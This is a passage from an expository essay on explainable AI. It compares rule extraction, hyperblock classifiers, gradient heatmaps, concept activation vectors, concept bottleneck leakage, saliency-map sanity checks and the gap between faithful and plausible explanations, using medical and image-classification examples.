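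But the rule does not match the model exactly. The model gives an object of 6.5 decimetres and 5.4 kilograms a score of 29.2, which puts it in class 2, while the rule puts it in class 1. If objects are spread evenly over the graph, the five rules and the line classify 5 percent of them differently. Ten rules would reduce this to 2.5 percent.

The number of rules grows quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose the hospital had a linear model instead of a network. With ten bands for age, ten for cholesterol and two for smoking, there would be 200 combinations, each with its own threshold for blood pressure. Kovalerchuk and colleagues concede that the set of rules can be quite large compared with a compact equation. They reply that nobody has to store it, since a program can generate the rule for each new case, and users can check the model by looking at the rules for a random sample. This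 is a good answer for a patient who wants one reason, but it is less helpful to a cardiologist who wants an overview of the model, because four weights are much shorter than 200 rules.

Rules also don't establish which attribute matters more. Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest judging this from the shape of a step, after an expert decides the smallest difference that matters for each attribute. For example, a step might be 10 metres long and 50 kilograms high. If differences under 2 metres and 5 kilograms are negligible, the step is 5 units long and 10 high, and the model is more sensitive to length. If the expert raises the weight threshold to 25 kilograms, the step is only 2 units high, and the model is more sensitive to weight. This reversal at least comes from an expert's judgement about what matters in the domain rather than from the choice of measurement units, as the earlier one did.

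Thresholds can also be arbitrary. *Boosting of Classification Models with Human-in-the-Loop Computational Visual Knowledge Discovery* (2025) notes that several thresholds may separate the training data equally well but classify new cases differently. The 160 in statement C might be such a threshold. The paper prefers rules without thresholds, such as $x_1 > x_2 > x_3 > x_4$. But these rules compare attributes directly, so the attributes need a common unit, which blood pressure and cholesterol level don't have.

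A single prediction of a linear classifier can be explained by an exact rule. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. In their example, a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or older based on which of four stations they like. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, it predicts "young", which scores 2.56 higher than "older".

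If all four answers took their least favourable values, the lead of "young" would fall to −12.26. The algorithm ranks the answers by how much of this fall each one prevents. Liking station 1 prevents 6.43 and disliking station 2 prevents 5.90. Together they prevent 12.33, which is enough to keep "young" just ahead. The rule is therefore "likes station 1 and dislikes station 2". The classifier always predicts "young" when both conditions hold, and no shorter rule would guarantee that prediction. The calculation takes little longer than sorting the features.

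Such a rule fixes each feature at its exact value. That works for yes-or-no answers, but a rule about patients who are exactly 67 with a blood pressure of exactly 172 would cover almost nobody else. The staircase covers more cases per rule but makes some errors.

The model would still multiply and add whichever kind of rule the hospital printed. The same classifier is quasi-explainable when presented as a formula and explainable as a set of rules, so the vocabulary test classifies descriptions of models rather than the models themselves.

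A more thorough remedy is to train a model that consists of rules from the start. Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, motivate this with a made-up formula for heart disease:

$$\frac{0.5\ \text{weight}}{1.3\ \text{age} + 2.1\ \text{smoking status}} - 9.04\ \text{cholesterol}.$$

A cardiologist would know every noun in it but, without mathematical training, could not judge whether it agrees with medical knowledge. A hyperblock instead gives a minimum and maximum for each attribute, chosen so that the training cases inside all belong to one class. The algorithm merges blocks where it can and drops any range that isn't needed to exclude the other class.

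On 683 breast-tumour records with nine attributes, this took about 10 blocks and 28 conditions on average. With a backup method for cases outside every block, accuracy was 96.6 percent, compared with 95.4 for a linear classifier and 96.9 for a random forest, so using only domain terms barely reduced accuracy on this task. An earlier version reached 97.7 percent but needed about 339 conditions. A single block with four conditions covered 93 percent of the benign cases.

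Handwritten digits were much harder. Even after simplification, the model had 2,534 blocks and 1.43 million conditions, or about 560 per block. The blocks covered only 70 percent of the test images, and overall accuracy was 94.4 percent, compared with 99.77 percent for a neural network that Snyder and colleagues cite. They point out that a person can still trace each decision. But each condition concerns the brightness of one pixel, and people don't describe digits in those terms. Kovalerchuk and colleagues themselves say that a branch with 50 conditions is too long to follow easily, and suggest replacing exact inequalities with words such as "large" and "small".

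### Systems that reason over domain knowledge

Some researchers would not accept even statement C as an explanation. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, write that rules show how a model makes decisions but not why. They begin with three categories of system. In an opaque system, the user cannot see how inputs lead to outputs. In an interpretable system, the user can study and understand the mathematics. A comprehensible system produces symbols with its output, usually words or pictures, that help the user relate the output to the input.

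Doran and colleagues count regression models as interpretable because users can compare the weights to find each feature's relative importance. This comparison is unreliable, because measuring a feature in metres instead of decimetres changes its weight but not its importance. A comprehensible system may be a black box inside, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls a "communicating black box". Doran and colleagues compare such a system to a doctor who tells a patient which test results led to the diagnosis without explaining how the tests work. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) considers the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems unnecessary in practice, since hidden workings matter only because they limit how accurately an explanation can describe the model.

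Doran and colleagues' main demand, which does not depend on these categories, is that a "truly explainable" system do the reasoning itself. They argue that interpretable and comprehensible systems only enable users to construct explanations, which may differ with the users' background knowledge. A truly explainable system would pass its symbols to a reasoning engine, along with a knowledge base of relationships between domain concepts, and the engine would deduce how the symbols relate to the decision.

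For the heart-attack patient, the symbols might be "pressure 172" and "high risk". The knowledge base could contain the facts that 172 is high, that sustained high pressure damages arteries, and that damaged arteries make a heart attack more likely. The engine would link these facts and print the whole chain, so the patient would get both D and its connection to the rating. Kovalerchuk and colleagues leave this step to the expert who decides whether to accept the model.

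This is a stricter requirement, but meeting it does not guarantee a better explanation of the prediction. XPLAIN could meet it faithfully because it had used its medical facts to write the program. An engine attached to a trained network has only the symbols and the decision, so its chain of reasoning could be as unfaithful as one of Wick's reconstructions. Doran and colleagues hope to use methods that extract symbolic rules from networks, which would help if the extracted rules were accurate. Clancey's problem of where to stop also applies, although Doran and colleagues accept that a complete explanation may not be desirable, because doctors simplify for their patients.

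### Missing theories, divided experts and new terms

Kovalerchuk and colleagues ask what an explanation should look like in a domain without much theory, such as predicting film ratings, and do not answer the question. Their vocabulary test still works there, since genre, director and length are all ordinary terms. But experts have little knowledge with which to judge the model, so it may never become explained, and a reasoning engine would have little to reason over. The lack of theory makes the model hard to justify, but it doesn't make its predictions hard to explain. For example, the true reason for a prediction can be that the viewer rated three westerns highly.

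Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, propose questioning experts to recover knowledge that nobody has written down. In their example, a research team decides whether to apply for funding based on whether it understands the call, has the resources and has an innovative approach. If an expert says that innovation alone is enough to go ahead, the program can infer the same answer for the three combinations that add understanding, resources or both. Twenty yes-or-no factors have over a million combinations, too many to ask an expert about one by one. The method works only where improving a condition never makes the decision less favourable, and the result records one person's judgement rather than a theory.

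The 2020 survey also leaves open what to do when experts disagree. Kovalerchuk and Fegley build a separate model of each expert's reasoning so that a team can see where its members differ. The definition of "explained" also needs to be applied to each expert separately. One cardiologist may accept the hospital's network while another, who would put the threshold at 140, does not. The network is then explained for the first and only explainable for the second, so the hospital has to specify for whom when it calls the network "explained".

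People may also want domain terms at different levels of detail. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) groups a model's attributes into broader factors, so that "smoker", "former smoker" and "current smoker" become one factor and four types of radiotherapy become another. Doctors would probably prefer the grouped version, while AI specialists looking for faults might want to see each attribute separately.

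Accurate models often come before the theory that explains them. Kovalerchuk and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of Kepler, who discovered his laws of planetary motion empirically. By their definitions, such a model is explainable at first and becomes explained later, which seems right. But Kepler's third law is a hard case for the vocabulary test. It states that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Astronomers knew what periods and distances were, but they had no accepted theory that gave meaning to the square of one and the cube of the other. Kovalerchuk and colleagues are suspicious of features such as a sum of cube roots of vital signs for the same reason. A strict examiner in 1619 could have called Kepler's law a quasi-explanation, and would have had to change that judgment after Newton derived the law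 from gravity in 1687.

Their definition allows for this with the word "yet", but that makes the test's result depend on the date. Medicine has also adopted sums of unlike things. Since the 1950s, doctors and midwives have used the Apgar score, which adds ratings of a newborn's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A term can therefore stop being foreign with no change in the model or the sentence. A ban on foreign terms would also exclude anything a model had learned that people have no name for.

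Kovalerchuk and colleagues say they are not asking anyone to stop developing models with quasi-explanations, and they accept explaining one black box with another, as in a heatmap of a boat, as a first step. They don't know whether every such explanation can become a deeper one, and they concede that making models explainable often loses information and fidelity. They also leave open how many foreign terms an explanation can contain and still be useful. That is partly an empirical question, and they describe a measure from Muggleton and colleagues that could help answer it by testing how accurately people apply a model to new cases after studying it briefly. A cardiologist who had learned what a point on the hospital's score means might do quite well on this measure with statement B.

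## From highlighted inputs to domain concepts

Doctors already have names for the inputs of the heart-attack network. A network that classifies photographs takes in the brightness of thousands of pixels, and individual pixels have no names. For such a network, a version of statement B ("Systolic pressure added 0.8 to the score") would fail the vocabulary test because it would refer to a single pixel. The usual solution is to colour the important pixels and let viewers describe what they see. Some newer methods also try to supply the description.

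### Computing a gradient heatmap

To make a gradient heatmap, software runs a photograph through the network and picks the score of one class, such as "boat". It then works backwards through the layers to find the slope of that score with respect to each pixel. The heat at pixel $i$ is the size of the slope:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and the network has two hidden units. The first unit computes $g(2x_1 - x_2)$ and has an activation of 1.6. The second computes $g(x_2 - 2x_3)$, but its sum is −0.6, so its activation is zero. The score is three times the first activation plus four times the second, or 4.8. Working backwards from the score, we get a slope of 3 × 2 = 6 for the first pixel and 3 × (−1) = −3 for the second. The slope for the third pixel is zero because it feeds only the second unit,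 which is off. The heat values, which ignore sign, are 6, 3 and 0.

Blackening the third pixel would turn the second unit on and raise the score to 5.6, even though the pixel looks irrelevant. Its slope doesn't show this because a slope predicts only the effect of a small change. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) describes several extensions, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from a black image to the real one. This often gives a fuller picture, but here it would still assign zero to the third pixel, because the second unit stays off along the whole path. Grad-CAM, another popular method, follows the slopes back only as far as the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map.

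A slope can have a clear meaning and still need interpretation. *Probing an AI regression model for hand bone age determination* takes a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, and computes the slope of the predicted age with respect to each pixel's brightness. All four regions it compares contribute to the prediction. The slopes contain no information about bones, so the author interprets the pattern using atlases of bone growth, which show that the wrist changes most in young children.

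### The boat and the mast

Kovalerchuk and colleagues illustrate this with the boat photograph from Montavon and colleagues' tutorial. The heatmap highlights the pixels of a mast, so a viewer naturally concludes that the network recognised the boat by its mast. The viewer has to know already what a mast is and how it differs from other objects, because the heatmap contains only positions and intensities. Kovalerchuk and colleagues therefore call it a shallow explanation. Tracing gradients shows how the software found the pixels, but it doesn't explain, in terms of boats, why these are the right ones.

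"Mast" is also only one guess about what the network detected. The network might respond to any thin vertical line against a pale background, and the heatmap could look the same. One way to check would be to replace the mast with a lamppost, though someone has to think of that alternative first. If the boat score stayed high, "it saw the mast" would be a poor description of what the network does.

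In medical imaging, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call this problem the "interpretability gap". Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe how it can mislead a doctor. Suppose a system diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist looks there, finds a feature that suggests melanoma, and assumes that the system used it. The highlighting shows only where the system found something, so this assumption is confirmation bias. If the area contains no diagnostic feature, the dermatologist can't tell what the diagnosis depended on. If it contains both a real feature and a surgical skin mark, the highlighting can't show which of the two mattered.

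Chanda and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues would rely instead on thorough validation, meaning tests on data from inside and outside the hospital. Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is important but argue that doctors also need the gap closed. I think they are right about individual cases, because validation can show that a system is correct 95 percent of the time, but a doctor looking at one mole wants to know whether this diagnosis came from the mole or the skin mark.

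### Which attributes, and how the model used them

The heatmap's limitation applies to other explanations too. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish "attribute identity" explanations, which list the attributes a model used, from "attribute use" explanations, which meaningfully describe how it used them. Saliency maps and importance rankings only identify attributes, while decision trees and chains of rules also describe how the model used them. Their working test is whether an explanation includes information about decision boundaries, the points where the output would change.

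By this test, statement B is an attribute identity explanation. It quantifies blood pressure's contribution, but a doctor can't tell from it at what pressure the rating would change. Statement C ("The model rates patients over 60 with pressure above 160 as high risk") describes how the model uses the attributes. Montavon and colleagues define an explanation as a collection of contributing features. Sheh and Monteath find this definition too narrow because it covers only attribute identity. They suspect that many disputes over whether neural networks are explainable arise because people expect different types of explanation.

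More detail about the network does not necessarily help. At the extreme, someone could print out every weight and activation, which would amount to repeating statement A ("Unit 212 in layer 3 had activation 4.1") millions of times. The printout would be completely faithful, and a patient reader could use it to recompute the output. But ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 25 million weights, which would fill 50,000 pages at 500 numbers a page. Sheh and Monteath conclude that for all but the most trivial problems, such a printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

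A heatmap also doesn't show how the model came to use those attributes. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation that includes the training data and background knowledge a "model" explanation. Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which parts of the image caused the error, and also what in the training caused it, because that might reveal where else the system will make the same mistake.

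### Translation and approximation

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, ask which of a user's questions XAI methods can answer at all. They imagine Alice, whose spam filter has flagged an email. She could reasonably ask:

- Why did the filter classify this email as spam?
- How does the filter distinguish spam from other email?
- What distinguishes spam from other email in the training data?
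- How does the filter work?
- Does it work like the filter I used before?
- Why does its classification differ from my opinion?
- What distinguishes spam from normal email in general?

Renftle and colleagues argue that current methods mainly address how the spam filter distinguishes spam from other email. What makes an email spam in general is a question about the world, and ordinary machine learning can already look for differences in the training data. Comparing the filter with another model or with a person gives a trivial answer, because complex models hardly ever work like either. Explaining why the filter flagged a particular email, or how it works, requires knowing how it was built and trained, which attribution methods ignore.

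Renftle and colleagues rule out the question "why this email?", which is odd because most XAI methods claim to answer it. They take it to ask for something like Sheh and Monteath's model explanation. But suppose the filter classifies emails by the sender's domain. Then "this email came from a blocked domain" gives Alice the reason in terms she can use, without mentioning training. Renftle and colleagues derive such an answer themselves from an account of how the filter distinguishes spam, so they disagree with other researchers more about the word "why" than about what the methods can do. Alice's question about her own opinion also has a better answer than "complex models differ from people", because she could learn which attributes the filter uses that she doesn't.

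They restate the remaining question for all models: how can one represent a model as a simple function of interpreted attributes? Interpreted attributes are ones that people can understand and talk about, such as a word or the sender's domain. Technical attributes exist only for machine learning. The boundary depends on the user. An IP address is an interpreted attribute for a mail server administrator but may be a technical one for Alice. A pathologist may understand a patch of similar pixels that would mean nothing to someone working on self-driving cars.

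The question contains two separate problems, approximation and translation. Approximation means finding a simpler function whose outputs match the model's, and Renftle and colleagues call the degree of match "fidelity". Translation means replacing technical attributes with interpreted ones. It is trivial if the filter's only input is a bit that is 1 when an email contains the word "money". It is harder if the filter uses a number computed from the whole email that correlates with the word's presence, because someone has to discover the correlation. Translation is impossible if the number corresponds to nothing people have a term for.

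Simplifying a model's formula can make its terms harder to understand. Suppose a filter uses the counts of 300 words in a complicated formula. An analyst finds that the rule "spam if $p$ is above 4", where $p$ is a single weighted sum of the counts, reproduces 99 percent of the filter's decisions. Alice understood the word counts, but she doesn't know what $p$ represents.

The analyst then notices that $p$ is usually high when an email contains "money", and changes the rule to "spam if the email contains 'money'". Alice can understand this rule, but it doesn't always match the filter. Suppose the filter flags 200 out of 1,000 emails, and "money" appears in 150 of those and in 30 of the other 800. The new rule then differs from the filter on 50 + 30 = 80 emails, so its fidelity is 92 percent, though even a rule that never flags anything would score 80 percent. The analyst could add conditions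 about prizes, urgency and known senders to recover the lost fidelity, but each one would make the rule longer.

For images, Renftle and colleagues recommend combining approximation with translation. A short function of pixel brightness can't classify photographs accurately, because most of the network's complexity goes into recognising shapes and objects. An explanation can skip that part, since people already think in shapes and objects. For the boat photograph, this would mean translating the network's activations into "mast", "hull" and "water", then looking for a simple rule that connects these to "boat". Renftle and colleagues found that translation had received less attention than approximation, and that methods for combining them remained an open challenge.

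### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known translation method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It tests whether a trained network is sensitive to a concept that a person has chosen. We could use it to test whether the boat network is sensitive to the concept "mast" instead of guessing from the heatmap.

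We collect photographs of masts and random photographs, run both sets through the network, and record the activations in one layer. We then train a linear classifier to separate the activations for masts from the others. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the mast activations. If the layer had only two units, the vector might be $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and we would make the activations more mast-like by raising the first unit by 0.8 for every 0.6 added to the second.

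Next, we take a photograph $x$ of a boat. Let $a(x)$ be its activations in this layer and $h$ the function by which the rest of the network turns them into a boat score. The directional derivative measures how quickly the score changes as the activations move a little way along $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a(x) + \varepsilon v) - h(a(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

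If the slopes of the boat score with respect to the two units are 2 and −1, then $S$ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, so a more mast-like activation raises the boat score. In another photograph, the slopes might be −1 and 1, which gives −0.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of boat photographs for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 84 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.84.

A classifier can often find a direction that separates two small sets of images, even if the images within each set have nothing meaningful in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random sets and check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value they would expect for a meaningless concept.

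The researchers also compared TCAV with saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate how much each one relied on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. People who were shown saliency maps from the networks and asked whether the image or the caption mattered more were right only 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

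TCAV replaces the viewer's guess about the mast with a measurement, but the measurement depends on the example photographs. Most photographs of masts also include water and sky, so the vector may partly represent "sea". Adding sea views without masts to the comparison set would help. The score also counts only the sign of each derivative, so 84 tiny increases and 84 huge ones would both give 0.84.

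It is also difficult to use the derivative or the TCAV score to explain why the network classified one particular photograph as a boat. The derivative measures what adding something mast-like would do, so it can be positive for a photograph of a rowing boat with no mast. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which Montavon and colleagues distinguish from explaining what makes the image a boat. The TCAV score describes the whole class. Chanda and colleagues discuss two skin-cancer systems that used concept vectors, and point out that an analysis of a whole dataset is useful for checking a network's quality but can't explain the diagnosis of an individual lesion.

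Someone must also think of the concepts and find examples of them. Renftle and colleagues consider the main limitation of methods like this to be that they need a large collection of labelled concepts, though they mention later work that extracts candidate concepts automatically. If the network relied on something without a name, a list of ordinary boat parts would miss it.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

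Another approach is to build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, has two stages. The first estimates a list of named concepts from the image, and the second calculates the output from those estimates alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

One of their tasks is to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. The concepts are findings that radiologists already look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model computes the grade only from its estimates of these findings, so nobody has to test afterwards whether it uses them. A doctor who disagrees with the estimate for bone spurs can correct it and see how the grade changes, which would be impossible with a heatmap. The disadvantage is that someone has to label the concepts in the training images, which Hoarau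 and colleagues chose to avoid in their own method.

But a number named after a concept can also carry other information. Suppose some of the X-rays come from a specialist clinic with sicker patients, and its scanner leaves a faint mark on the images. When bone spurs are present, the first stage might output 0.95 for images from the clinic and 0.85 for all others. The second stage could learn to give a worse grade when the value is above 0.9. A doctor would read both values as "bone spurs present" and attribute the worse grade to the spurs, when the actual reason was the clinic.

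Researchers call this leakage. It is most likely when developers train the two stages together to minimise a combined error,

$$L = L_{\text{grade}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the accuracy of the concepts matters. If hiding the clinic in the value for bone spurs improves the grades enough, training will favour it even though the concept estimates get slightly worse.

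Rounding every concept to "yes" or "no" would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. However, the first stage could still reveal which clinic the scan came from by wrongly reporting some unimportant finding whenever it detects the scanner's mark. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that the natural ways of preventing leakage do not fully work.

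Developers can remove much of the incentive by training the second stage separately on the concepts as doctors labelled them, so that it never learns to read a hidden signal. If the list of concepts leaves out something important, the model then loses accuracy, which shows that the named concepts were not enough to account for the leaky model's better predictions. In a leaky model, good accuracy and a medical-sounding explanation hide the same gap in the list.

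### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Heatmaps need no concept labels, which is one reason they remain common. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* finds that only 18.8 percent of the studies it covers used any explainability method. Most of those used Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, while concept-based explanations remained largely unexplored. Because most of the explanations in these studies are heatmaps, it matters whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned.

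Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made new heatmaps at each stage. The randomised network can no longer recognise anything, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned. They also trained networks to memorise randomly shuffled labels, which had no connection to the images. Heatmaps from these networks should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

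Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed when the higher layers were random. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients backwards, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Both methods produce sharp outlines that people find convincing, but Adebayo and colleagues showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces similar pictures.

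This is a serious problem in skin cancer diagnosis. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* points out that the border of a mole often matters for diagnosing melanoma, so doctors could mistake an outline produced by edge detection for a clinical finding. In the paper's comparison, however, most methods failed to highlight the borders, and only Grad-CAM did well.

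Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, but even a program that coloured pixels at random would pass, because its maps would always change. Grad-CAM also passes, but a viewer still has to recognise the part of the boat it highlights as the mast.

### Recent tests of heatmaps and concepts

More recent evaluations combine several tests. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration, propose four criteria for heatmaps of medical images. A heatmap should be consistent when the image changes slightly, plausible to experts, faithful to the model, and useful for the clinical task. The researchers tested two heatmap methods, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, against the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was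 and could vary the radiation dose without exposing anyone.

The heatmaps changed noticeably with the dose and with rotation of the image, even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM, which removes parts of the network to measure what each contributes, was more plausible and more faithful than Eigen-CAM. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that their faithfulness test assumes that a loss of accuracy after they disturb the network reflects a change in its reasoning, when the loss could have other causes.

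They also propose applying the criteria in order, with plausibility before faithfulness, so that experts spend time only on heatmaps that pass. I think this order is a mistake. In their example, a flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the image's background. A faithful heatmap would highlight this information and fail the plausibility test, so the hospital would discard the heatmap that exposed the flaw.

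*Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* has a similar weakness. In it, Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024) score a heatmap by its overlap with parts of an object that people have outlined and named. Suppose a bird's head covers 1,000 pixels and the heatmap highlights 600 of them, a recall of 0.6. If 80 percent of all the highlighted pixels are on the bird, the precision is 0.8, and the score for the head is

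$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 0.69.$$

The median score was 0.61 for ResNet-50, which misclassified 20.1 percent of the images, and 0.39 for an older network, VGG-16, which misclassified 28.4 percent.

This replaces the viewer's vague impression with a named part and a number, which partly translates the heatmap into domain concepts. But the person who drew the outline supplied the name, and the score doesn't show that the network treats the head as a head, any more than the boat heatmap shows that it recognises masts. A higher score isn't always better, either. If a network recognised birds by their beaks alone, an accurate heatmap would get low scores for the wings and tail.

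Even experts can find saliency maps inadequate. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) asked seven radiologists to assess saliency maps for a muscle disease. On one measure of overlap, the maps scored between 0.05 and 0.41, compared with 0.47 to 0.97 for reference masks. The radiologists complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic", fell in the wrong places and missed relevant areas. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

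Some developers now acknowledge the limits of their maps. *EffAtt-LungNet*, which classifies images of lung tissue, presents Grad-CAM maps alongside maps of the network's attention weights. The highlighted regions look plausible, but no pathologist had marked the images for comparison. The paper therefore treats the maps, in effect, as hints, and warns that they don't show that the regions are diagnostic structures or causal features used by the model.

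Concept explanations are also becoming more rigorous, though a "concept" is not always something a person could name. Hoarau and colleagues define a concept as whatever information activates a particular unit, and deliberately don't require it to be interpretable. Their method looks for a set of units in the next-to-last layer that guarantees the prediction, where removing any unit would lose that guarantee. It then makes a heatmap for those units only. Marques-Silva and colleagues' example of the radio listener follows the same logic, with stations instead of units.

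Suppose a network has three such units with activations between 0 and 1, and that "cat" leads "dog" by

$$3z_1 + 2z_2 - z_3 - 0.5.$$

For one photograph, the activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the lead is 3.7. If we fix only the first unit at 0.9, the worst case for "cat" is that the second falls to 0 and the third rises to 1. The lead is then 2.7 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.2, so the first unit is enough to guarantee "cat". The second unit is also enough, because fixing it at 0.8 leaves a lead of at least 1.6 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.1.

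Either unit is therefore a valid explanation by this definition, and the two could produce quite different heatmaps. Hoarau and colleagues note that the result depends on the order in which the search considers the units. The guarantee also requires activations with known limits, which many modern networks don't have. It is a much stronger claim than an ordinary heatmap can support, but it is about units. If the first unit responds to pointed ears, someone still has to discover that before they can translate "the first unit guarantees 'cat'" into "the network classified the image as a cat because of the pointed ears".

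## Accounts in domain terms that are not true of the model

Suppose someone translates "the first unit guarantees 'cat'" into "the network classified the image as a cat because of the pointed ears". If the unit responds to fur rather than ears, the translation is false, even though it is easy to read and nothing in its wording shows the mistake. Statement C ("The model rates patients over 60 with pressure above 160 as high risk") can be false in the same way.

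### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects how the model reached its decision (faithfulness). Researchers often confuse the two. One of the paper's examples is a system with an extra component that writes a sentence explaining each decision. If developers train this component on explanations written by people, it learns to produce sentences that sound right to people, with no guarantee that they match how the model decided.

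An account can be faithful to the model or not, whether it uses the model's terms or the domain's, so there are four combinations. The table shows which one each statement about the heart-attack patient belongs to. A is "Unit 212 in layer 3 had activation 4.1", B is "Systolic pressure added 0.8 to the score", and D is "Sustained high pressure damages arteries".

| | Faithful to the network | Not faithful to the network |
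|---|---|---|
| **Domain terms** | C, if the network does rate patients this way | C, if the network ignores blood pressure; D, if someone then offers it as the reason for the score |
| **Foreign terms** | A, if the recorded activation is correct; B, if the calculation is correct and names its reference patient | A, if the activation belongs to another patient; B, if the method ignores what the network learned |

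D itself makes no claim about the network. It is in the table only as an answer to "why 2.1?", where it would imply that blood pressure affected the score. B is in the bottom row because Kovalerchuk and colleagues consider its arithmetic foreign to medicine.

C has the same wording in both cells of the top row, so it passes a test of vocabulary in both. A cardiologist would also accept it, because it agrees with medical knowledge. Even a comparison with the network's past ratings might miss the problem. Suppose that 200 of the hospital's patients are over 60 with pressure above 160, and that the network rates 170 of them as high risk because of their age and cholesterol. C is then right about 85 percent of the patients it covers, although blood pressure had no effect on any of their scores. To find this out, someone would have to change only the blood pressure in a patient's record and run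 the network again.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst possible outcome. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an account that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the account were full of unit numbers, the judge would at least know that they did not understand the model.

They also argue that people cannot test faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Such ratings measure plausibility. Comparing explanations with the reasons that people consider correct also measures plausibility, because a faithful explanation of a model's mistake may look wrong to an expert.

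An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would put more trust in predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and so make better decisions. The highlights would help users spot errors but would be false as an account of which words the model relied on.

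Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information. It will usually be wrong for some input. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or groups of inputs. C might be accurate for patients between 60 and 80 but fail for patients over 80, if the few in the training records were unusually healthy. It would still be a good explanation for the 67-year-old, as long as the hospital knew that it failed for patients over 80.

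### Evidence and its interpretation

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide an explanation into two parts. Evidence is objective information from the model, such as its weights, gradients or activations. An interpretation is a function that gives this evidence a meaning. For a model $M$ with input $x$ and output $\hat{y}$, an explanation of one prediction is

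$$E = g(e, x, \hat{y}, M),$$

where $e$ is the evidence and $g$ is the interpretation. The result has to answer a "why" question from the user. (This is yet another meaning of "interpretation", different from both Montavon's and Broniatowski's.)

Rizzo and colleagues hold that evidence has no inherent meaning. For example, the activation of 4.1 in statement A could mean almost anything. Suppose an engineer proposes that unit 212 responds to high blood pressure and raises the score. Combined with A, this would give the patient a reason for the 2.1. But it is a hypothesis, and Rizzo and colleagues require a good interpretation to be testable and to specify what depends on what. The engineer could test it by varying the blood pressure to see whether the unit's activation changes with it, then setting the unit to zero to see whether the score falls.

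In these terms, a hint is evidence whose interpretation is missing or unsupported. Statement A has no interpretation. The heatmap of the boat usually comes with one, "it saw the mast", but this is unsupported until someone tests it. Rizzo and colleagues define "explanation" more broadly, so the heatmap and the guess about the mast together count as an explanation, whether or not that explanation is faithful.

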